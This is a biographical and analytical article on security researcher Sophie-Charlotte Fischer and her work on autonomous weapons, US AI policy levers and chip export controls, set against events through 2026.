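# Sophie-Charlotte Fischer: career, publications and views on AI and international security

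## Education, career and early work

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer is a security policy researcher who writes about how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect relations between states. She did doctoral research at the Center for Security Studies (CSS) of ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. Her early publications are about autonomous weapons. By 2018 she was writing about the technological rivalry between the United States and China, and she later wrote about what it means for allies and for small countries such as Switzerland.

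### Education and posts

The fullest account of Fischer's training is *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*, an undated profile by Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation. She took a BA in liberal arts and sciences at University College Maastricht in the Netherlands and an MA in international security studies at Sciences Po Paris. She also worked with the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school for officers and officials, and with the Asia-Pacific branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. She gained further experience at the German Institute for Human Rights and the German Federal Foreign Office. The profile gives no years for the degrees or posts, so their exact order is unconfirmed.

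The first firm date is 2015, when Fischer held a Mercator Fellowship on International Affairs. In her project on lethal autonomous weapon systems, she looked for new models of regulating "emerging dual-use technologies", which have both civilian and military uses. The same image recognition software, for example, can sort holiday photographs or pick out a vehicle for attack. Governments have long regulated such technologies through export controls, which forbid or license the transfer of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or buyers. EPFL, ETH's sister university in Lausanne, warns staff in its guidance *Export Control* that sending research results, prototypes or software out of Switzerland may fall under these controls.

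By 2017, Fischer was a PhD candidate at CSS, following a Mercator fellowship, according to the contributor note in a journal article from that year. Stiftung Mercator describes her doctoral research as being "at the intersection of technology development, security policy and political economy" and also lists her affiliation with GovAI.

As of early December 2026, the award of Fischer's doctorate is unconfirmed, as are the title, year, supervisors and argument of a thesis. ETH Zurich's Research Collection, the university's publications archive, listed 26 items under her name in March 2026. Her latest confirmed publications are CSS works from 2023, and no later post is confirmed. GovAI's *Team* page, which covers current staff and affiliates, did not list her on 26 November 2026. The dates her affiliation with GovAI began and ended are unconfirmed.

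### CSS and GovAI

CSS is a research and policy advice centre for Swiss and international security policy. It combines research, teaching and consulting, trains junior researchers and informs the public, according to *The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich*, a short profile by the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources. Andreas Wenger was its director in the years when Fischer published there. He is professor of international and Swiss security policy at ETH, according to the author note to Dunn Cavelty and Wenger's *Cyber Security Politics*.

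Because of that mixed audience, she wrote short analyses for officials and general readers as well as journal articles and book chapters. The analyses appeared in German, French and English.

GovAI has a narrower focus. It dates its mission to 2016, and in its early years it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched long-term risks to humanity. Jade Leung was one of its co-founders, according to an undated Fundación Bankinter profile from that period. In its 2023 annual report, GovAI said it aimed to help governments and companies that felt pressure to act on AI but had few concrete policy proposals and struggled to hire or train people who could write them. It has since left Oxford and is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary. Its recent work includes research on risk management at companies that build the most capable AI systems. In 2025, for example,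 GovAI researchers developed frameworks for outside reviews of whether these companies comply with their obligations.

Fischer's two affiliations gave her different readers. CSS serves security policymakers, many of them Swiss, and AI is one of its many subjects. GovAI focuses on AI and what governments and companies should do about it. Fischer wrote the 2021 report on the US government's policy levers with a team at GovAI, but most of her other publications came out of Zurich.

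### Co-authors and subjects

Fischer's archive page at ETH Zurich lists work with colleagues on a fairly wide range of topics. Her first co-author on the list is Michael Haas, with whom she published the 2017 article on autonomous weapons. Haas was then a researcher in the Global Security team at CSS and a doctoral student at Kiel University, particularly interested in air and missile power. By that time Fischer had also co-written a chapter on regulating autonomous weapons for the *Routledge Handbook of Security Studies*, so she continued to work on the theme of the Mercator project in her first years in Zurich.

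In 2018 she published a single-author analysis of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. She linked the plan to the Chinese government's aims of a more innovative economy, a modern military and more influence abroad. She judged that the United States was still ahead, but China's ambitions had already led observers to speak of a new technology race. Much of her later work starts from this contest.

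In 2020 Fischer, Kevin Kohler and Wenger wrote an analysis of digital technologies in the coronavirus pandemic. They found that governments used these tools very differently, and that people debating them in public often forgot how closely a technology depends on the society that adopts it. Fischer and Wenger also co-wrote the proposal for a politically neutral AI research hub in Switzerland.

In 2022, prompted by the war in Ukraine, Amos Dossi and Fischer wrote a chapter for the *Bulletin zur schweizerischen Sicherheitspolitik*, a yearbook on Swiss security policy, comparing Switzerland's cooperation with its neighbours on internal security and on defence. On internal security, the country had built a dense network of multilateral ties since the 1990s, backed by firm institutions. On defence, it had kept cooperation at the working level and preferred arrangements with one partner or a few.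 Dossi and Fischer judged that this had served Switzerland well for a long time, but that the changed security situation and partner states' adjustments called for a broader set of arrangements. They outlined specific options based on CSS analyses and the views of outside experts.

Fischer's 2022 piece on France under Emmanuel Macron presented the country as Europe's pioneer in the geopolitics of technology. In 2023, she wrote the CSS study *US-China Interdependence: Implications for Switzerland* with Michiel Foulon and Julian Kamasa. That year she also contributed a chapter on allied export controls to the annual volume *Strategic Trends* and published an analysis of China's space programme. Across these works, the focus shifts from individual weapons to the industries and supply chains that make them possible.

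### Autonomous weapons and targeted killing

Haas and Fischer's article *The evolution of targeted killing practices* (2017) appeared in *Contemporary Security Policy*. Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a specific person whom a state has selected in advance. Heller (2023) adopts a UN special rapporteur's definition of an autonomous weapon as a robotic weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

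In 2017 most of the debate on targeted killing concerned American drone strikes against suspected terrorists. Haas and Fischer considered how advanced Western militaries would use autonomous aircraft. They argue that these militaries will use new weapons to carry out their existing theories of how to win wars, which include strikes on an opponent's leadership. In an endnote they add that the Obama administration's drone campaign was itself very much in line with this military thinking, even though civilian White House staff and the CIA had an outsized say in how it ran. On this reading, the campaign applied a general idea that a state could also use against other opponents.

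A remotely flown drone needs a data link to its crew, and a capable enemy can jam the link or shoot down a slow aircraft. An autonomous weapon that finds its own target depends less on the link, which makes strikes against a well-armed state more feasible. Haas and Fischer expected these new capabilities, combined with existing doctrine, to favour the spread of targeted killing beyond military counter-terrorism to other situations, including conflicts between states.

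They were most concerned about the effect on international order. They thought counter-terrorism had already weakened long-standing norms on when and against whom states may use force, and that more targeted killing would weaken them further. The article belongs to a special issue edited by Martin Senn and Jodok Troy, whose *Introduction* offers a framework for understanding how such norms change. In this framework, states' use of violence and how they talk about it interact with the ideas, norms and rules that make up the order. Repeated practice can thus change a rule without anyone amending a treaty. Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, similarly argues that the design and use of drones and autonomous weapons can shape new norms both deliberately and tacitly.

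Haas and Fischer thought international regulation was unlikely to prevent the outcome. They put somewhat more hope in the wish of political and military leaders to keep central control of operations, since a president who wants to approve each strike has a reason not to leave the choice to a machine. They wrote that this could reduce the effect but not eliminate it. In an endnote, they pointed to early signs of a less centralised procedure under the first Trump administration.

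Some scholars dispute that targeted killing erodes norms. The special issue later became a book, Senn and Troy's *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* (2020), and one of its other chapters, on norms against assassination, is titled "Friction, not erosion". Simon Frankel Pratt, who studied the origins of the American programme inside the CIA, concludes that officials and lawyers changed what "assassination" covers, but that the prohibitions on it survived and continued to shape how the United States uses force.

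This is a serious objection to talk of the ban's collapse, but it undermines Haas and Fischer's argument less than it may seem to. A ban that no longer covers drone strikes on named individuals permits killings it might once have stopped, even if officials sincerely respect the rest of it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as weakening. Their focus also differs, since Pratt examines the American campaign against terrorists, whereas Haas and Fischer were mainly worried about what would come after it.

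Later events partly support them. Targeted killing has spread to conflicts between states. *Article 51 self defence against individuals*, a legal study of targeted killing, mentions the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 and Ukraine's systematic attacks on high-ranking Russian officers with the help of American intelligence. *The Return of Assassination*, an opinion article in South Asia Times, adds the killing of Iran's leader Ali Khamenei in 2026 and warns of the same danger of an ever wider reading of self-defence.

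Autonomous weapons have spread too. Heller counts offensive uses of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh within about three years, as well as Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones. But these are mostly battlefield weapons, and a remotely piloted aircraft carried out the Soleimani strike. The two developments that Haas and Fischer linked have both happened, but so far largely separately. States did not need autonomy to kill one another's commanders, which suggests the article was stronger on doctrine and political will than on technology as a cause.

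### The Geneva decision of November 2026

In the nine years since they expressed doubts about regulation, diplomacy has continued, mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Before its review conference in Geneva, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that members negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and complete a draft by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument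 on autonomous weapons*).

Governments at the conference agreed on 21 November only that experts should spend two years drawing up rules, and left open whether the result will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up a mandate that most others want. The Lausanne law professor Andreas R. Ziegler's website carried the news under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

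So far, Haas and Fischer's forecast about regulation has held. Autonomous weapons appeared in several wars before states had agreed on any rule specific to them. The text due by 2028 could still change that, but even a binding one might not address all of Haas and Fischer's concerns. A state could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still use one to kill a foreign general in peacetime. Bode treats targeted killing under the law on when states may resort to force, and human control over weapons under the law on how they must fight once a war has begun. The Geneva talks mainly concern the second field. Before the conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, likewise asked what new rules would mean for the protection of civilians.

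A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would come closer to addressing Haas and Fischer's concern. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, argued for such a ban in *Targeting people* (2019) but stressed that it would not be enough by itself. The ban would prohibit the weapons Haas and Fischer feared but still let states use piloted drones.

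## The US government's tools for steering AI

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) sets out how the US government, given its national security concerns, might try to influence AI research, development and deployment at home and abroad. Fischer is the first of eight authors on this GovAI report, published in March 2021. They use "policy lever" to mean a legal or financial tool with which a government can promote, steer or restrict a technology.

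They covered only tools that act mainly on people and organisations in the United States, work directly and rest on existing law. This excludes diplomacy, espionage, informal pressure, tax incentives and any new powers Congress might grant in an emergency. Visa rules and export controls still count as domestic because they limit whom American companies can hire and where they can sell. The term "AI technologies" includes the chips that AI runs on.

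The authors began with a list from their own earlier research and asked experts on the relevant laws what was missing. They then worked from public sources and expert advice, without searching systematically for every possible tool. They call their likelihood ratings subjective. The ratings are given in words, without percentages or dates, and depend largely on how easily officials could justify a tool on national security grounds. Readers can check them against events as a forecast. The authors wanted mainly to help other researchers, so they make no recommendations about whether the government should use any of these tools.

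### Three pairs of goals

Fischer and colleagues identify three things the government might want from AI, each of which it might also want to deny to a rival country. The first is AI technology for its defence and intelligence agencies, the second is a strong domestic AI industry, and the third is knowledge of where AI research is heading.

These goals often conflict. Blocking a Chinese investor protects an American start-up's designs but deprives the start-up of money. Vetting visas more strictly may stop some spies, but American companies rely heavily on foreign engineers. The authors count six of the ten levers as ones that could weaken the domestic AI industry.

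All three pairs concern national advantage. None concerns safety, an omission that would become important in 2026. *The Policy Playbook*, a similar survey of fifteen levers by the Washington think tank CSET, has safe deployment in line with a country's values as one of its three goals.

### The ten levers

The table lists the levers in the authors' order, from most to least likely.

| Lever | What it does | Rating in March 2021 |
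|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Pays for research projects and grants | In use; further use likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Limit foreign stakes in American companies | In use; further use likely |
| Export controls | Forbid or license transfers of technology | In use; further use likely |
| Visa vetting | Keeps out applicants who might pass on sensitive know-how | In limited use; further use plausible |
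| Expanded visa pathways | Bring in more foreign specialists | Major reform unlikely; smaller changes depend on the administration |
| Secrecy orders | Stop inventors from disclosing what is in a patent application | Possibly in isolated use; extensive use highly unlikely outside a security crisis |
| Prepublication screening | Invites researchers to submit papers for security review | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
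| Defense Production Act | Requires companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Antitrust enforcement | Constrains companies with great market power, or deliberately spares them | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classifies all information on a technology as soon as it exists | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |

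The US government's control over the research it funds varies widely by agency. The National Science Foundation relies on independent experts to choose projects and leaves the work to the grantees. At DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, programme managers help set the technical direction, and much of the work is secret.

The main body overseeing foreign investment is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews deals and advises the president on whether to block them. A 2018 law extended its authority from takeovers to minority stakes that give a foreign investor access to unpublished technical information.

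Export controls looked likely to grow. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for public comment on fourteen categories of emerging technology that it might control. The longest entry was for AI and included technologies from neural networks to speech recognition. Many companies and researchers objected that broad controls would hurt American business and the exchange of ideas. In early 2020 the department imposed controls on one narrow kind of AI software, for analysing geospatial imagery, though its controls on chips were already much wider.

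The authors also pointed to the "deemed exports" rule, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. They thought the government might extend the rule to keep foreigners away from AI work in American universities and companies.

Consular officers reviewing visa applications consult a classified Technology Alert List, and an old leaked version includes AI and neural networks. Loosening visa rules would address a common complaint among researchers. In a 2019 survey that the authors cite, nearly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to research there.

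Secrecy orders are harder to assess because the government does not disclose what they cover. There were 5,915 in effect in 2020. Some may have concerned AI, but the orders apply only to patent applications, and AI researchers often put their results online first.

Voluntary screening has worked before. In the early 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, began inviting cryptographers to submit papers for review before publication. The agency asked for few changes, which calmed fears of censorship. Fischer and her colleagues doubted that the AI community, which is much larger and moves faster, would accept such a scheme.

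The threat of an antitrust lawsuit may be as useful to the government as the lawsuit itself. Technology companies need good relations with Washington and spend heavily to avoid such cases. But a judge must find that any settlement is in the public interest, and it is unclear whether the judge can consider national security in that decision.

The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on nuclear weapons production secret from the start, even if a private researcher produced it. The authors included it to show how far the government once went. They thought an AI version would be very hard to enforce and would face First Amendment challenges.

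### Why Cold War tools fit AI badly

The government created many of these tools to compete with the Soviet Union, when it funded much of the world's advanced research. In 1960 the United States accounted for 69% of global research and development (R&D), and American defence research alone accounted for more than a third. By 2016 the American share had fallen to 28%, and China's was about 25%. Over the same period, the federal government's share of US R&D fell from 65% to 24%.

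As a result, Washington can no longer direct a technology simply by being its main sponsor. Private companies lead AI research, and they can sue, move abroad or threaten to do so. Supply chains cross borders much more than they did between the Cold War blocs. Some machines needed to make advanced chips come only from foreign companies, so a trade restriction can also hurt the country that imposes it.

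The third difference is that AI researchers share their results quickly across companies and countries. Even in cryptography, a much smaller field, officials struggled to hold back research done outside government. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the engineers' association IEEE that papers at an upcoming conference might break the law. The organisers passed the warning on to the speakers, and the conference went ahead.

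The R&D figures are good evidence that the government has lost its dominance as a funder, but weaker evidence that it cannot control AI. They cover every field of research, and a country with 28% of the total can still be home to the leading AI companies. If a few firms run the best models on their own servers, officials have fewer organizations to deal with than in an open academic field. The paper's argument about openness is stronger for published research than for commercial models that a company keeps to itself.

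### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and based it on emergency laws from the Second World War. Congress has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. The government used the act to respond to the coronavirus pandemic. The law expires unless Congress renews it.

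Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III allows loans, purchase commitments and other incentives to expand production. Title VII includes various powers, among them the power to block foreign takeovers, so the investment restrictions near the top of the paper's list rest partly on this act, which the paper lists eighth. Title VII also provides for the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of volunteers from industry who could join the government in an emergency.

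Titles I and III deal mainly with shortages. They let the government tell a factory to serve the army first or help it build another production line, but AI software does not run short the way factory goods do. Fischer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine why or how the government would use these titles on AI software and research. They thought it a little more plausible that the titles would be used on hardware, where the government might order specialised chips that the market did not supply or claim priority in private data centres.

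The reserve looked no more promising. Nobody can force a researcher to join, and even at the height of the Cold War it was underfunded and poorly run. The authors also pointed to hostility towards military work among leading AI researchers, citing the 2018 protests by Google employees. They concluded that the government was unlikely to use the act on AI unless security concerns rose substantially.

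Attitudes in the industry have since changed, at least among senior executives. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the US Army swore in four technology executives, from companies including Meta and Palantir, to a new innovation corps. The corps is separate from the reserve, and four executives are little evidence of what researchers in general would do. Still, their joining weakens the assumption that few people in the field would volunteer.

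### From a reporting duty to a threat

The government first used the act on AI in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI relied on it to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Biden's order, the first use of the act on AI, used it to collect information rather than to compel production. The authors had listed the act but had not considered this use. They gave only one motive for using it, keeping AI technology available for national security, and named federal funding as the only lever that would give the government insight into AI research.

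The second case came much closer to what they had in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the AI company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act so that the military could use its software anyway. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Two days later Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, these exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models, DW reported.

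Rozenshtein argues that whether a government demand is legal depends on exactly what it requires, and that ambiguities in the act help both sides. Ordering a company to sell the military a service it already sells to others is fairly close to the original purpose of Title I, but ordering it to build a different model without the company's usual limits goes much further.

The Pentagon has a serious argument on its side. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, point out that a lack of state control over private experts conflicts with democratic accountability for the use of force. On that view, elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses a tool. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had passed the act to mobilise the economy, not to extort American companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From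 Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She also warned that using it this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

No use of the act against Anthropic is confirmed, so strictly speaking this case doesn't contradict the rating. But by 2026 the military was using commercial models and had disagreed with a supplier about the terms, which made it easy to see why a government might want to use the act on software. The paper was more accurate about the obstacles. It had listed friction with AI companies as a drawback of the act, and Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that the Pentagon risked a massive legal fight and a setback to its own adoption of AI.

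### The export order of June 2026

Until 2026 the government had done little to control exports of AI software. Cremean (2025) found in *AI Export Controls* that the existing software rules covered only niche models whose developers keep the parameters private. Cremean thought agencies had held back because many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable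 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,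 but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The legal basis was also open to question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department cited a rule on military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The department had used the same method before, regularly sending individual companies private letters requiring licences for chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

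The department first relaxed the order for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Fischer and colleagues had correctly rated further export controls on AI as likely and identified the deemed-export rule that made foreign employees part of the problem. But they expected the government to use such controls to hold back a rival. This order treated allies' citizens and Chinese citizens alike, and for eighteen days it worked more like a product recall. The government was apparently worried that people could get round a model's safeguards. That concern belongs under CSET's goal of safe deployment and does not obviously fit any of the three pairs.

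The episode also complicates the argument that AI is hard to control because private companies lead it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that called the order a bad idea, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is persuasive for models that anyone can download, but Anthropic ran these models itself and had switched them off by midnight. Although officials could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, they could stop all access within hours.

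### Does a missed rating count against the report?

The authors made their rating of the Defense Production Act conditional, so if the government used the act after a substantial rise in security concerns, that would not prove them wrong. But they did not say how to recognise such a rise. If the only sign of it is that the government has started to use the act, no event could count against the rating.

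Johansen and Kruck offer a more independent test. They argue that governments want both the skills of private experts and control over them, but cannot maximize both. When technology changes quickly and great-power rivalry is strong, they expect governments to impose strict rules backed by sanctions. They find that the United States had already moved in this direction with autonomous weapons. Their work was published before either of the 2026 disputes. By this measure, the condition was probably met when Hegseth made his threat. Whether it was met in October 2023 is harder to say, because alarm about AI was growing but there was no obvious security crisis.

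A conditional forecast is useful only if readers can judge how likely the condition is. The authors did not estimate how fast security concerns would grow, which a reader in 2021 needed to know to predict whether the government would apply the act to AI companies. They did list what might change the ratings as a question for later research.

The condition does not excuse the other kind of miss. The authors rated each law by the uses they could foresee, but officials found new ones, using the Defense Production Act to collect safety reports and export controls to withdraw a commercial product. Both uses were imaginable without a crisis. Rating each likely use of a law would have been more informative than rating the law as a whole.

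The survey excluded informal influence, so it also did not cover some of what happened in 2026. In June OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product may comply without a formal order.

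## Export controls and America's allies

Five years before she wrote about allied export controls, Fischer assessed how close China was to leading the world in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she examined the State Council's July 2017 plan for China to catch up with the West by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. She found the targets ambitious and the means vague, and thought the plan's main purpose was to show that AI was a priority for the Communist Party's leaders. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

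At the time, the United States had more AI companies, patents and funding than China and employed most of the experienced researchers. Nvidia and Google made the most powerful AI chips. China published more AI papers, but they had less influence on other researchers. Fischer expected China to benefit from its huge amounts of data, its weak data protection rules and the close ties between its companies and its military. China's weak point was hardware. The country conceded in the plan that it had made no breakthrough in high-end AI chips, and in 2017 its science ministry invited bids for a chip that would outperform one of Nvidia's.

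Only the German version of the analysis, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), mentions the view that a technology race had already begun; the English version calls a race likely. Fischer criticised Washington for mostly reacting, by obstructing Chinese investment in American AI companies, while it had no AI strategy of its own. She also thought AI was hard to control, partly for the reasons she and her colleagues gave in 2021 and partly because software is intangible. Chips are easier to control, since they are physical goods and only a few companies can make the machines that produce the best ones.

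### From a few generations ahead to a freeze

Fischer discusses chips in *Silicon Curtain* (2023), a chapter that covers events up to mid-March of that year. She argues that the United States changed its aim under President Biden. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a few generations of technology behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the country now sought to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Fischer takes this to mean freezing China's progress in them.

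The controls that followed in October 2022 support Fischer's term "freezing". They restricted China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the know-how and parts China would need to build such machines itself. The US government would have had less reason to restrict all of these if it had wanted only to stay two generations ahead.

But no single country controls every part of chip production. American companies dominate the software for designing chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and China has the largest share of assembly and testing. A chip factory also needs more than 50 types of equipment, and the most advanced versions come from a few American, Japanese and Dutch companies.

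Fischer accepts that the United States has the strongest position in the industry but doubts that it can hold the choke points alone for long. The controls do little to stop Chinese customers who can buy from someone else. Foreign competitors may also take over business that American companies have to give up. This would leave the American companies with less to spend on research and reduce the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

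The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) makes the same point with an older example. In the 1970s, the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy enough to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear facilities, whereas no country dominates chips in that way.

The United States can get around this problem with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. When the first Trump administration used the rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, suppliers anywhere that used US-controlled equipment or software had to follow American restrictions on selling chips to the company. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to stop a sale of advanced chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

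Fischer acknowledges that this approach achieved some of its goals, but says it severely strained relations with allies. She also warns that foreign companies may respond by removing American parts from their products. The rule would then cover fewer goods, and Washington would have less power to coerce others in the future.

### Why CoCom is hard to repeat

In 1949–50 the United States persuaded its allies to set up CoCom, the committee that coordinated export controls against the Eastern bloc. Fischer thinks conditions were fairly favourable then because production was much less global, the allies depended on American aid after the Second World War, and they broadly agreed with Washington about the enemy. American companies and government agencies also produced most of the world's cutting-edge technology, about 70% in the 1970s by one estimate.

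That figure is rough, because Fischer took it second-hand from a 1985 article about CoCom and "cutting-edge technology" is much harder to count than research spending. Still, it fits the fall in the American share of global R&D that she and her colleagues described in 2021.

Even so, CoCom had problems. West Germany and Britain wanted more trade with the East, and companies resented losing customers. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union still obtained sensitive Western computers, semiconductors and lasers. A separate committee for China, with stricter rules, lasted only from 1952 to 1957. It ended because its members disagreed about how strict to be, even though America's allies needed Washington far more then than they do now.

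CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members share information and keep a joint list of arms and dual-use goods to control. Fischer considers it unsuitable for American aims towards China because members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. Nobody enforces the rules either, and Taiwan and Singapore are not members. The other export control groups cover only nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile technology.

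Newer forums had not filled the gap. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council helped coordinate controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but EU members were reluctant to use it against China. The Chip 4 Alliance, which Washington proposed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, started slowly because those three feared retaliation from Beijing. The export control experts Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf suggested a "CoCom 2.0" of technologically advanced democracies, but by early 2023 it had not been created. The Biden administration therefore imposed its October 2022 controls alone and tried to win over the allies afterwards.

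### Dutch and Japanese machines

The Netherlands and Japan mattered most because their companies make lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the next most advanced. Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment include Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The main American suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

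Unless the Dutch and Japanese governments joined the export controls, Chinese factories could keep buying lithography machines that American companies could not replace. Dutch and Japanese companies might also start making the types of equipment that American companies had dominated. The American companies were already losing Chinese customers, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that it could take up to nine months to get the allies to join.

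Fischer gives several reasons for the allies' hesitation. Washington saw China as its main competitor and a security threat. The EU saw China as a partner, competitor and rival, and was much more worried about Russia. Japan felt more threatened by China than Europe did, because of its location and disputes over islands and Taiwan. But China was also Japan's largest trading partner, and Tokyo Electron reportedly earned about a quarter of its revenue there.

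Both governments also objected to being told what to do. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not copy the American measures "one-to-one". But the war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan had reminded the allies how much they relied on American protection. Fischer thought this gave Washington considerable leverage, though it was unclear whether Washington had used it.

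In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an agreement in principle. Fischer called it a seeming success but expected the Dutch and Japanese controls to be milder than the American ones. Both countries introduced controls that year without naming China as the target, according to an interview in War on the Rocks. Washington then wanted to limit ASML's maintenance of machines already in China, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling*. Beijing retaliated against the chip controls by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, a response the same analysis describes as relatively mild.

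### The forecasts against events

Fischer expected the chip controls to be "just the beginning" and named quantum technology, biotechnology and clean energy as possible next targets. The Commerce Department later imposed export controls on two of the three, covering quantum computers and related equipment in September 2024 and some biotechnology laboratory equipment in January 2025. Clean energy is a poor candidate for controls because China already leads in it, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Why US Export Controls on Clean Tech Would Backfire* (2024) argues that they would hurt American companies and strain alliances.

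On 16 November 2026 the government also restricted remote access to advanced American chips, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Fischer did not mention this kind of control. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, so the chips never entered China. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries face extra licensing requirements. Fischer had pointed out that Singapore, among other countries, is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

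Her forecast that Washington would keep tightening its controls under any president has been less accurate. She reasoned that a tougher stance on China was one of the few things both parties agreed on. Trump's second administration did halt AI chip exports to China in April 2025. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*, by Becher, reports that three months later it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to stay within American limits. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump later agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% tariff.

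A January 2026 rule let the Commerce Department consider H200 applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, if the applicants met extra security requirements. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), though an approval does not mean that a sale was completed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

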